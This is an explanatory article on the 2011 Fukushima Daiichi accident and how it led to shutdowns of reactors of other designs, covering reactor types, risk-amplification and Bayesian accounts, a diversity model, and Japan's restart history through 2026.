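# How the Fukushima accident affected nuclear reactors of other designs

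## The Fukushima accident and the world's reactor types

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed knocked out power and cooling at a six-reactor nuclear plant on Japan's north-eastern coast. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions tore open three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl in 1986.

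All six units at Fukushima Daiichi were boiling water reactors (BWRs), in which the cooling water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011) lists 441 power reactors in operation at the end of 2010, only 92 of them BWRs. The accident's political effects extended well beyond BWRs. Japan idled all its power reactors, Germany shut eight units within days, and the European Union tested every nuclear plant on its territory. Most of these reactors differed from the ones that failed. The United States, which had more BWRs than Japan, kept running them.

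### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split frees neutrons that split more nuclei, and control rods stop this chain reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons. But the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, and operators cannot stop this. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% an hour later and 1% within a day. After that it falls much more slowly.

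In a large plant with a thermal output of 3 gigawatts, decay heat of one per cent is still 30 million watts (Touran, 2011), enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. Operators have to keep replacing the water or remove the heat some other way. Otherwise the water level drops and exposes the fuel rods, and the fuel heats up until it melts. As it heats up, the metal tubes around it react with steam and produce hydrogen, which can explode when it meets air.

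Since decay heat comes from the fuel, every type of power reactor has it.

### The accident

The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the work of about 180 experts from 42 countries, reconstructs events almost hour by hour. When the earthquake struck at 14:46, Units 1, 2 and 3 were at full power and Units 4, 5 and 6 were down for refuelling and maintenance. Sensors detected the ground motion, and the protection system inserted the control rods into the three running cores. The shaking also damaged switchgear and power lines, cutting the plant off from the grid. The on-site diesel generators started automatically, and the plant worked as designed for about fifty minutes.

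During that time the reactors depended on different cooling systems, which partly explains why they later melted at such different times. Unit 1, an earlier design, had an isolation condenser. Steam flowed from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of cold water, condensed there and ran back by gravity. In Units 2 and 3, steam from the reactor spun a small turbine, which drove a pump that pushed water into the core. Both systems could move water without mains electricity, but their valves and controls needed battery power.

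The first tsunami wave stayed below the seawall, which engineers had sized for 5.5 metres. The second came ten minutes later and reached 14 or 15 metres. It flooded the seawater pumps on the shore and the reactor and turbine buildings, damaging electrical equipment on the ground and lower floors. Of thirteen emergency diesel generators, only one, an air-cooled machine at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Two other air-cooled generators seem to have survived undamaged, but the water ruined the switchgear that connected them. Units 1 to 5 now had neither grid power nor backup alternating current, a condition called a station blackout.

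Nuclear plants carry batteries in case other power sources fail, and those at Fukushima Daiichi could supply power for eight hours. But the flood also cut off battery power in Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors.

Unit 1 was the first reactor to fail. Just before the wave arrived, its operators had closed a valve on the isolation condenser, following a procedure that protects the vessel from cooling too fast. With the indicators out, they did not know which valves were open. They tried to restart the system roughly three hours later, but it did not work. The IAEA estimates that core damage began four to five hours after the tsunami and that molten fuel broke through the bottom of the vessel after six to eight hours. Fresh water first reached the reactor at 04:00 the next morning, from a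 fire engine that carried one tonne and had to keep returning to the tank to refill. At 15:36 that day, hydrogen that had leaked out of the containment exploded and blew the top off the building.

Unit 3 kept its batteries for about two days, and its steam-driven pumps ran for a total of about 34 hours. Then the operators turned off the last of these pumps because they feared it would break and leak radioactive steam outside the containment. They meant to switch to a low-pressure fire pump, but the relief valves would not open, and the pressure in the reactor rose too high for the fire pump to push water in. Staff collected batteries from cars to power the valves. The core began to melt about 43 hours after the tsunami, and the building exploded on 14 March.

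The pump in Unit 2 was designed to run for at least four hours, but it ran for about 68 with no battery power and nobody controlling it. After it failed, the operators were slow to lower the pressure, and the core began to melt about 76 hours after the tsunami. The containment failed on the morning of 15 March. Unit 4 exploded around the same time. Its core held no fuel, but hydrogen had flowed in from Unit 3 through a shared ventilation system.

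Units 5 and 6 survived. They had been shut down long enough to produce much less heat, and workers powered Unit 5 from Unit 6's one working generator, using a line the plant had installed almost a decade earlier. Both units reached cold shutdown on 20 March. Outside power returned to Units 1 and 2 that same day, after nine days of blackout, and to Units 3 and 4 after more than fourteen days.

At 20:50 on the first evening, Fukushima Prefecture ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to evacuate, and half an hour later the prime minister extended this to 3 kilometres. The evacuation zone grew to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 that evening. On 15 March the authorities told everyone between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. Many evacuees had still not returned home four years later.

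### What kinds of reactor the world was running

Reactor types differ mainly in their coolant, which carries heat out of the core, and their moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The technical columns below follow the World Nuclear Association's *2009 WNA Pocket Guide* (2009), and the counts are IAEA figures for the end of 2010.

| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Route of steam to turbine | Units | Where |
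|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water (PWR), including the Soviet VVER | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Separate circuit | 269 | US 69, France 58, Japan 24, South Korea 17, Russia 16, Ukraine 15, Germany 11, others |
| Boiling water (BWR) | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Straight from the core | 92 | US 35, Japan 30, Sweden 7, Germany 6, others |
| Heavy water, mostly CANDU and its relatives | Heavy water | Heavy water | Separate circuit | 46 | Canada 18, India 17, South Korea 4, others |
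| Gas-cooled | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Separate circuit | 18 | Britain |
| Water-cooled graphite, mostly RBMK | Ordinary water | Graphite | Straight from the core | 15 | Russia |
| Fast | Sodium | None | Separate circuit | 1 | Russia |

France ran only PWRs and Canada only heavy-water reactors. Britain had 18 gas-cooled reactors and one PWR. Japan, the United States and Germany each ran both PWRs and BWRs.

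Units 1 to 5 at Fukushima Daiichi had an early General Electric containment called the Mark I. A steel vessel shaped like an upside-down light bulb surrounds the reactor, and beneath it is a ring-shaped chamber half full of water. Steam that escapes from the reactor condenses in the water, so the containment can be small. But once the water gets hot, steam and hydrogen quickly fill the small space and the pressure rises sharply. Nitrogen inside the vessel prevents hydrogen from burning there, but hydrogen that leaks into the surrounding building can still burn. Several American BWRs had the same containment.

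A PWR keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling. The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. The containment is usually much larger than a Mark I. During a station blackout, a PWR can shed heat through its steam generators as long as they receive water. If that supply stops for long enough, the fuel overheats too. VVERs, the Soviet line of PWRs, were operating in 2011 in Russia, Ukraine, much of central and eastern Europe, Finland and China.

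The RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, boils water in tubes that run through a stack of graphite. The Chernobyl plant had no containment vessel. The CANDU also uses tubes instead of one large pressure vessel, but with heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Heavy water absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium. Britain's gas-cooled reactors blow carbon dioxide through a graphite core, so their coolant cannot boil away.

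### How much of the blame lies with the design

Some of the damage resulted from how these particular units worked. In Unit 1, valves on the isolation condenser closed automatically when their control power failed, which disabled the one cooling system that could have run on gravity. To vent the containment, workers had to open valves using compressed air or by hand in high radiation, and at Unit 1 the release came 14.5 hours after the order to vent.

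But four other plants on the same stretch of coast also had BWRs. The earthquake and tsunami hit them to differing degrees, and every unit running there shut down safely. Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi also had a Mark I containment and lost all its AC power, but its core stayed intact. So reactor type can hardly explain why some reactors melted down and others did not.

The plant's site explains more of the accident than its reactor type does. The ground was originally about 35 metres above the sea, but the builders lowered it before placing the reactors. The designers first planned for a flood level of 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a port in the same prefecture in 1960. They took the lack of any record of large earthquakes directly offshore as support for this low figure.

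The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, later had reason to doubt that number. In 2009 it raised its estimate to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation, using a model from a Japanese government research body, that gave a wave of around 15 metres, very close to the height of the 2011 tsunami. TEPCO and other utilities asked an engineering society to review the models, but TEPCO took no interim precautions. It had also had a small warning in 1991, when a leaking pipe at Unit 1 let water into the room that housed the emergency power system. Its accident guidelines did not cover several reactors failing at once, or a control room with no instruments.

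The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not make TEPCO act on the higher estimates. NISA belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. The law fixed the type and frequency of its inspections, and no regulation required operators to prepare for accidents worse than those in the original design. IAEA reviewers had pointed out the missing regulation in 2007.

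Those same reviewers had judged NISA effectively independent in its decisions. But Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reports that a commission of Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings after the accident and found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture". Those hearings put the commission in a better position to judge than the reviewers. In a passage included in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed collusion between government, regulators and TEPCO, and attributed the root causes to the organisations rather than to any individual's competence.

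TEPCO had assumed that power would come back quickly and that only one unit would be in trouble at a time. The IAEA notes that this was in line with typical practice abroad, so the accident cannot be put down to Japanese practice alone.

### Lessons, contagion and shutdowns in common

A generic lesson is a weakness that one accident reveals and that reactors of other designs share. Flooding is a good example because it had affected other designs before Fukushima. In 1999 a storm surge flooded two PWRs at Le Blayais in France. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at India's Madras plant, which has heavy-water reactors.

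Policy contagion means that an accident at one reactor leads to restrictions on others that had no accident. On 30 May 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition announced that all 17 German reactors would close by 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear power by country*. Eleven of the 17 were PWRs. The term applies whether or not a restriction is justified. For example, it includes a regulator's order for watertight doors at a PWR because of Fukushima, which may rest on a sound lesson that applies across reactor designs.

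A correlated shutdown takes many reactors out of service at once for one shared reason, technical or political. Japan's is the most relevant example here because its 24 PWRs eventually stood idle along with its BWRs. Design diversity, the use of different reactor types and models, offers some protection against a shared defect, since a defect in one design need not exist in the others. When the reason is political, how much diversity helps depends largely on who orders the shutdown.

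### Who can stop a reactor

The automatic protection system acts fastest, and on 11 March it shut down Units 1 to 3 before anyone had made a decision. Operators can also shut a reactor down by hand, and the company that owns it can keep it off for repairs or because it loses money.

A regulator can order a shutdown or refuse permission to restart if the law clearly gives it that power. In Japan before 2011, it was not fully clear which body could issue binding safety instructions without delay. Command was also confused during the accident. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned the site superintendent and asked him to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1, but the superintendent kept pumping. In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had clearer responsibilities.

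Governments can close reactors by law, as Germany's did, or press companies to close them. When residents sue, a judge may suspend a licence or forbid an operator to run a particular unit. The power of local authorities varies widely between countries. Japanese governors have no statutory veto over a restart, but companies customarily wait for their consent.

A reactor can keep running only if all of these parties agree or at least do not intervene, since any one of them with enough authority can stop it. They also act on different scales. A regulator usually examines the design and site of a single unit, and a court usually considers a particular plant, but a parliament can close every reactor in the country with one vote.

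## How an accident at one plant can stop plants of other designs

A government that shuts down its PWRs because some BWRs have melted down may be responding to public alarm, or it may have learned something from the accident that applies to PWRs. It is often hard to tell which. Theories of public alarm come mostly from psychology and political science, while economists and statisticians have studied how much one accident should change estimates of the risk of another.

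### Social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why events that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and economic damage. Their main example was Three Mile Island, an American plant where the core of a PWR partly melted in 1979. They thought the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter rules and reduced reactor operation worldwide.

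The idea of amplification comes from communications theory, in which a signal travels from a source through transmitters to a receiver. Each transmitter strengthens some parts of the signal and weakens others before passing it on. After an accident, the transmitters, which Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, are scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups, friends and co-workers. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk described in the message grew as they passed it on.

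Amplification begins while the information is still spreading. Heavy coverage can increase alarm even if it is accurate and balanced, because it revives memories of earlier accidents. Disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports also increase alarm. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Some words also bring frightening images to mind, as "nuclear energy" makes many people think of a mushroom cloud.

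The next stage is society's response. People judge the news with mental shortcuts and by their own values. Political groups take up the issue and their positions harden. A place or technology can acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it. People also treat the event as a sign of what is coming. Kasperson and colleagues call this the event's signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar. A small reactor accident can cause far more if people conclude that the managers do not understand or control the technology.

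Signal value is probably the most important part of the theory for reactors of other designs. People who conclude that Mark I containments are too small have no reason to worry about a PWR, but they would have reason to worry about every nuclear plant if they concluded that plant operators conceal risks.

The effects then spread from the victims to the company, the rest of the industry and sometimes other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues give an example from cheesemaking. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. These effects can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown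 and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

The theory describes such chains better than it forecasts them. It covers attenuation as well as amplification (Kasperson and colleagues mention the public's weak interest in radon and smoking), so it fits both a country that closes its reactors and one that keeps them. They left open whether it would ever predict particular responses. They also rejected the idea of a "true" risk that the public distorts, so their framework is poorly suited to proving that a shutdown was an overreaction. Fukushima was also a major accident, whereas Kasperson's restatement of the theory a year later, *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012), stressed cases of low-level exposure, where expert and public judgements differ most.

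### Focusing events and organised opponents

Alarm over an accident closes a reactor only if it leads someone to decide to close it. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some of them change policy. He calls such disasters focusing events, which he defines as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. Officials therefore have little chance to settle on an account of the event before everyone else has heard about it.

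*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, says such events expose possible policy failures, mobilise people and open a "window of opportunity" for change. It traces the idea to the political scientist John Kingdon, who thought that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately and that policy changes when they come together. If he was right, groups that already have a proposal gain most from an accident. An anti-nuclear movement with members, friendly politicians and a draft closure plan can act within days, and its plan usually covers every reactor in the country because it opposes nuclear power in general.

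Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, argue that countries with nuclear power tend to have stronger anti-nuclear coalitions, and that reactors under construction give opponents an obvious target. Journalists contribute by looking for the domestic angle on a distant event, which media researchers call domestication. After Fukushima, a high share of newspaper articles in Germany and Belgium, but not in Britain, dealt with what the accident meant at home. Such articles are about whichever reactors are near their readers. Latré and colleagues also expected a free press to strengthen the accident's effect on public opinion, but their survey data from 41 countries did not support this.

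### What an accident can reasonably teach

Some of what looks like contagion is ordinary learning. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, explains it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new data:

p(H | d) = p(H) × p(d | H) / p(d)

Here H is a hypothesis, d is the new observation, and p(H | d) is the probability of H once d is known. If d was more likely under H than it was overall, the fraction is greater than 1 and belief in H goes up. If d and H are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and belief in H stays the same.

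How much a reactor accident should count against other designs depends on whether they share its suspected cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the national regulator is lax, and that a lax regulator makes accidents five times as likely. After one accident at a reactor of another design, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to about 36%. The observer's estimate of the accident rate at a pressurized water reactor (PWR) under the same regulator then rises by about 70%, although no PWR has failed. The estimate for a PWR in another country, under an unconnected regulator, does not change. The same reasoning applies to a belief about an operator that runs several types of reactor.

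Plants of different designs can also share a source of hazard estimates. Lévêque describes how a national research institute modelled earthquake risk for every nuclear plant in Japan. It put the yearly chance of a quake above magnitude 8 at Fukushima Daiichi at less than 1 in 50,000, but historical records show six on that coast since 869, or roughly one every 200 years. Such a large error casts doubt on the institute's figures for PWR sites too. But at Onagawa, another plant on that coast, the model agreed with the historical record. Checking each site separately would therefore give grounds to stop some plants and leave others running.

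Estimates of how much Fukushima should raise the expected worldwide accident rate depend on the statistical model. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted Fukushima as one accident and added it to nine earlier core melts. When they assumed that every reactor had always carried the same yearly risk, the estimated rate rose by 8%. Combining the record with estimates from earlier American safety studies gave an increase of 7% or 8%. Because most of the melts happened early, they then allowed the risk to decline over the decades. This made the pre-Fukushima estimate much lower, and adding Fukushima more than tripled it. In their preferred model, which gives more weight to recent years, the estimated risk rose tenfold.

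They preferred it because the simpler models treat each year's accidents as independent of the last year's, even though mostly the same reactors are running, with the same technology and gaps in knowledge. In the 2014 version of the study, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that this assumption fails when less serious accidents are counted. Two careful people could therefore raise their estimates by 8% or by 900% after Fukushima, depending on how much they think the reactors of the 1960s have in common with today's. But these models pool all reactor types, so they cannot show how much a BWR accident should change an estimate for PWRs.

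### Four routes from one reactor to another

Reactors of different designs can share a regulator, the public's trust, safety assumptions and sources of finance. An accident at a reactor of one design can affect reactors of other designs through any of these.

Plants with the same regulator depend on the judgement of the same officials for their licences. In Japan, NISA had approved the PWRs as well as Fukushima Daiichi. If an agency turns out to have let one operator ignore warnings, its other approvals become much less reliable, and its successor may want to check every plant again. These checks could take longer in a mixed fleet, because the staff would need to know several designs. The effect is mostly limited to plants in the same country.

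An accident at one plant can also reduce public trust in plants of other designs. Kasperson and colleagues list loss of trust among the secondary effects of an accident, along with lower acceptance of other technologies. Voters, local officials and people who bring lawsuits may withdraw their consent from a plant even if nobody has found fault with its engineering. A technical difference between reactors helps keep their consent only if they know about it and believe whoever explains it.

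The strongest case for restricting other designs is that they may rely on the same mistaken safety assumptions. TEPCO expected power to return quickly, and according to Lévêque, safety studies generally assumed that it would be back within 24 hours. A PWR whose engineers relied on that assumption has the same gap in its defences. An extra generator or pump may be enough to close the gap, so a shutdown for this reason need not last long.

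An accident at one plant can affect the finances of others through their insurers, lenders and owners. Lévêque roughly calculates that an accident costing €1,000 billion and happening once in 100,000 years of reactor operation has an expected cost of about €1 per megawatt-hour of electricity. An 8% increase in the probability adds 8 cents. A tenfold increase brings the cost to €10, a serious amount when a megawatt-hour costs several tens of euros to generate. Insurers and lenders could demand more from every reactor owner on that basis. Plants with the same owner are linked more directly. Lévêque cites a provisional estimate of about $100 billion for the damage from Fukushima, and a company facing a bill that size has less money for its other plants, whatever their type.

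### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how far design diversity can help. In the model, a country has ten reactors. Each design has a 1% chance per year of being found to have a defect that shuts down every reactor of that design. There is also a 1% chance per year of a major accident somewhere in the world, and such an accident has a 20% chance of leading the government to stop all ten reactors.

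If all ten share one design, either a defect or the government can stop them together. The yearly chance is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01 × 0.20) ≈ 1.2%

With ten independent designs, defects alone would stop every plant only if each design had a separate defect in the same year, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. The political risk is still 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%, and adding an eleventh design would not lower it.

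Adding a second design provides almost all of the benefit. With five reactors of one type and five of another, the chance that all ten stop falls to 0.21%. Diversity does not change the average number of reactors lost to defects. With ten designs, the country has nearly a 10% chance each year of losing at least one reactor to a defect, compared with a 1% chance of losing all ten when they share one design.

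The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. The last column of the table splits the ten reactors equally between two governments that decide independently.

| Chance that an accident leads a government to stop everything | One design, one government | Ten designs, one government | Ten designs, two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
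| 100% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At 5%, ten designs make a total stop about twenty times less likely than one design. At 100%, they only halve the risk. At 20%, a second government cuts the remaining risk by a factor of five, which no number of extra designs could do. But it also makes it more likely that some reactors stop, with a 0.36% chance that at least one government stops its five. If one government copies the other, the chance that all ten stop goes back to 0.2%.

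The 1% chance of a major accident is probably low. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years from past accidents, or about one every eight years for the 441 reactors of 2010. Lévêque's count of 11 melted cores in 14,400 reactor-years gives an even higher rate, though it counts the three Fukushima melts separately and includes some little-known partial melts from the 1960s. Safety studies have usually predicted one melt per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, or a 0.4% to 4% chance a year worldwide. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, if every core melt counted as a major accident, the political risk in the example would be 2.4% a year, more than the risk from a defect in a single shared design.

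Real designs are also less independent than those in the model, because they may share suppliers or flood estimates. If one defect in ten affected every design, the risk for the mixed fleet would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. A country with many designs gains less operating experience with each, which could make accidents more likely. The model also treats a one-week shutdown the same as permanent closure, and it leaves out courts, governors and bankrupt owners.

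Its most doubtful assumption is that the 20% stays the same however many designs there are. A government that distinguishes between reactors might stop only those that resemble the one that failed. Diversity would then reduce the political risk too, because the government would have a reason to keep some plants running. Social amplification suggests that frightened voters will not make such distinctions, although Bayes' rule suggests that informed officials sometimes should. Neither theory gives a value for the 20% or shows which route stopped a particular reactor. A PWR that is idle because its seawall is too low looks much like one that is idle because nobody trusts its owner. Telling them apart requires knowing who ordered the shutdown, on what grounds, and what had to happen before it was lifted.

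## How all of Japan's reactors came to stop

Japan's 54 reactors stopped without anyone ordering it. Operators had to shut each reactor for inspection roughly every thirteen months, and after March 2011 they did not restart the ones they had shut, so it took only about one inspection cycle for all of them to stop. Fourteen months after the accident, Japan was generating no nuclear electricity, which had previously met about 30% of its demand, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

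### Closure by inspection

A routine inspection takes a few months. The most recent one at Genkai 3, a PWR on the southern island of Kyushu, ran from 30 June to 27 October 2026. Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection* reports that crews replaced 64 of the 193 fuel assemblies and examined the turbines. The operator then runs the reactor on a trial basis for several weeks before resuming commercial operation.

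The earthquake stopped eleven reactors, all BWRs on the north-east coast. Reactors elsewhere kept running until their next inspection was due. To restart one, a company traditionally needed the goodwill of the prefecture and the host town, with which it had signed a safety agreement. Restarts after ordinary inspections had rarely been controversial before 2011, but after the accident governors expected companies to ask them first, and the companies complied.

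The government intervened directly once. On 6 May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo. His stated reason was the site, where government seismologists expected a magnitude 8 earthquake within decades, rather than the design of the reactors, which were BWRs. Kan had no legal power to order the closure, but Chubu's board agreed three days later, and the two running units stopped within the week.

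The other plants might have restarted that summer. In June the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, declared that the operators' emergency measures (mainly extra power trucks and pumps) were sufficient, and asked for local consent to restart two PWRs at Genkai. The town's mayor agreed on 4 July. Two days later Kan's government announced that reactors would first have to go through stress tests, and the mayor withdrew his consent. Genkai's owner, Kyushu Electric, then admitted that its managers had asked employees to pose as ordinary citizens and email their support to a televised public meeting about the restart.

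In the stress tests, operators calculated how far an earthquake or tsunami could exceed the design level before the fuel was damaged, and how long the plant could last without power or cooling. The tests had a preliminary version for reactors awaiting restart and a fuller one for the whole fleet. Neither had a pass mark, so a good result did not oblige anyone to let a reactor run.

Only Tomari 3, a PWR on the northern island of Hokkaido, completed its return to service in this period. It had begun its trial run when the earthquake struck, and it resumed commercial operation in August 2011 with the governor's approval. After TEPCO shut down Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, on the Sea of Japan coast, in late March 2012, Tomari 3 was the only reactor still running. It stopped on 5 May, leaving Japan without nuclear electricity for the first time since 1970.

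### The exception at Ohi

Kansai Electric, which supplies Osaka and depended heavily on nuclear power, warned of shortages that summer. Two of its PWRs, Ohi 3 and 4, were the furthest along in the stress tests. Calculations showed that they could withstand 1.8 times the shaking they were designed for and a tsunami of 11.4 metres, four times the height their designers had assumed.

The governor of Fukui, the prefecture where Ohi stands, wanted the prime minister to tell the country that it needed the reactors. Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, did so on television on 8 June 2012. The governor consented, and both units restarted in July. They ran until their next inspections in September 2013, which left Japan with no operating reactors again, this time for almost two years.

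The restart at Ohi is good evidence that consent was the obstacle in 2012. The two units' engineering had barely changed since they stopped, and some of the promised protection, including a higher seawall, was still unbuilt. But the law had changed by the time they shut down again.

### A new regulator and its standards

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It was legally an independent commission, with a "no-return rule" to keep staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Kanna Mitsuta of the campaign group FoE Japan doubts that this was enough. In *劣化する原子力規制*, a set of slides on the decline of nuclear regulation, Mitsuta (2026) complains that the NRA repeatedly meets the industry's association but never meets critical experts, and that it reviews operators' own evaluations without checking the underlying data.

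The NRA's new standards took effect on 8 July 2013, and existing reactors had to meet them before running again. Owners had to recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami that could strike each site, and to show that no fault under important buildings had moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. They also had to install backup power and pumps for an accident worse than the original design allowed for.

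From then on, an idle reactor needed a permit as well as the governor's agreement to restart. According to the NRA's *令和７年度原子力規制委員会年次報告の概要*, a summary of its annual report for the year to March 2026, eleven companies have applied for permits for 27 reactors, two of which were still under construction in 2011. The NRA has approved 18.

One of the standards could also shut down reactors that had already restarted. It requires each plant to have a separate facility from which staff can cool the reactor after a terrorist attack, and owners had to build it within five years of the approval of the main plant's construction plan. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline at Sendai, its other plant, and had to stop both PWRs there in 2020. Most other owners missed the deadline too. In February 2026 the NRA rejected their request for three more years because it found no concrete justification for it. In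 April, however, it decided that the five years would instead begin once inspectors have cleared the main plant for use.

### Judges

Residents who failed to persuade a governor or the NRA could go to court. A judgment in an ordinary lawsuit has no effect while the company appeals, but a provisional injunction binds the company immediately.

In April 2015 a judge in Fukui forbade Kansai Electric to restart two PWRs at its Takahama plant, ruling that the NRA's standards were too lenient. A different judge in the same court lifted the ban that December. Takahama 3 was running again by March 2016, when a court in neighbouring Shiga prefecture ordered it to stop, and it stayed off for over a year until a higher court reversed the decision. In December 2017 judges in Hiroshima barred Ikata 3, a PWR on the island of Shikoku, from running because they feared an eruption of Mount Aso, a volcano about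 130 kilometres away. Another panel lifted that injunction in 2018, and a third imposed a new one in 2020 that lasted until March 2021.

All the reactors that judges took out of service were PWRs, because no BWRs were running at the time.

### The order of return

By early December 2026, fifteen reactors had restarted under the new standards. Twelve are PWRs.

| Reactors | Type | Owner | NRA permit | First restart |
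|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 and 2 | PWR | Kyushu | 2014 | 2015 |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | PWR | Kansai | 2015 | 2016 |
| Ikata 3 | PWR | Shikoku | 2015 | 2016 |
| Ohi 3 and 4 | PWR | Kansai | 2017 | 2018 |
| Genkai 3 and 4 | PWR | Kyushu | 2017 | 2018 |
| Mihama 3 | PWR | Kansai | 2016 | 2021 |
| Takahama 1 and 2 | PWR | Kansai | 2016 | 2023 |
| Onagawa 2 | BWR | Tohoku | 2020 | 2024 |
| Shimane 2 | BWR | Chugoku | 2021 | 2024 |
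| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | BWR | TEPCO | 2017 | 2026 |

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, an advanced version of the BWR, restarted in January 2026 after being shut down for 13 years and 10 months, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). It was the first reactor TEPCO had restarted since the accident. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that a second unit at the plant will restart later than planned because TEPCO has found a construction problem. Tomari 3, the last reactor to stop in 2012, should restart in 2027.

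Fewer than 15 reactors run at any one time. In mid-September 2026, 11 were running, 20 were offline and more than 20 were being decommissioned, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Routine inspections account for part of the gap. Genkai 3, for instance, was offline for inspection that month.

### Design, site or owner

Twelve of the 24 PWRs that Japan had in 2010 have restarted, compared with three of the 30 BWRs. The obvious explanation is that the reactors that melted down at Fukushima were BWRs.

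The 2013 standards required BWRs to have a filtered vent before they could restart. The vent releases pressure from the containment while trapping most of the radioactive material. PWRs have larger containments, so their owners could install the vents later. PWR owners also applied sooner, filing for twelve reactors within a week of the standards taking effect, while the first BWR application came in late September. But this eleven-week difference can hardly account for the nine years between the first PWR restart and the first BWR restart.

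TEPCO's reputation doesn't explain the gap either. The company owned 17 of the 30 BWRs, including all ten at its two Fukushima plants, which lowers the overall BWR restart rate. But only two of the other 13 BWRs have restarted, or 15%, which is still far below the rate for PWRs.

Several of the exceptions were due to geology at the site. Tomari 3 had entered service only in 2009, and its owner applied for review on the first possible day, but the review took twelve years and included a long dispute over whether a fault at the site was active. In 2024 the NRA refused a permit to Tsuruga 2, another PWR, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. The NRA had earlier halted that review because the owner had tampered with geological data, according to a news report collected in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics / 特集*.

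Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the best test of how much the owner mattered. Its units 6 and 7 were the first BWRs to obtain permits, in December 2017, so the NRA had accepted both the design and the site. Onagawa 2, on the coast hit by the 2011 tsunami, got its permit more than two years later but restarted first. TEPCO was held back mostly by its own record. In 2021 the NRA barred it from loading fuel at the plant after an employee used a colleague's ID card to enter the control room and intruder alarms were left broken. The NRA kept the ban in place in May 2023, and within about a week an employee lost documents left on the roof of a car. The ban ended that December, but Niigata's governor did not consent to a restart until November 2025. Even then the NRA was dealing with two new cases, from June and October 2025, in which TEPCO staff had mishandled confidential security information.

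A reactor's type seems to have affected how soon it could restart, while site and owner decided many individual cases. These effects are hard to separate because type, owner and region overlap almost completely in Japan. Kansai, Kyushu, Shikoku and Hokkaido Electric had only PWRs, and most other companies had only BWRs. Japan Atomic Power was the only company that owned both, and none of its reactors has restarted.

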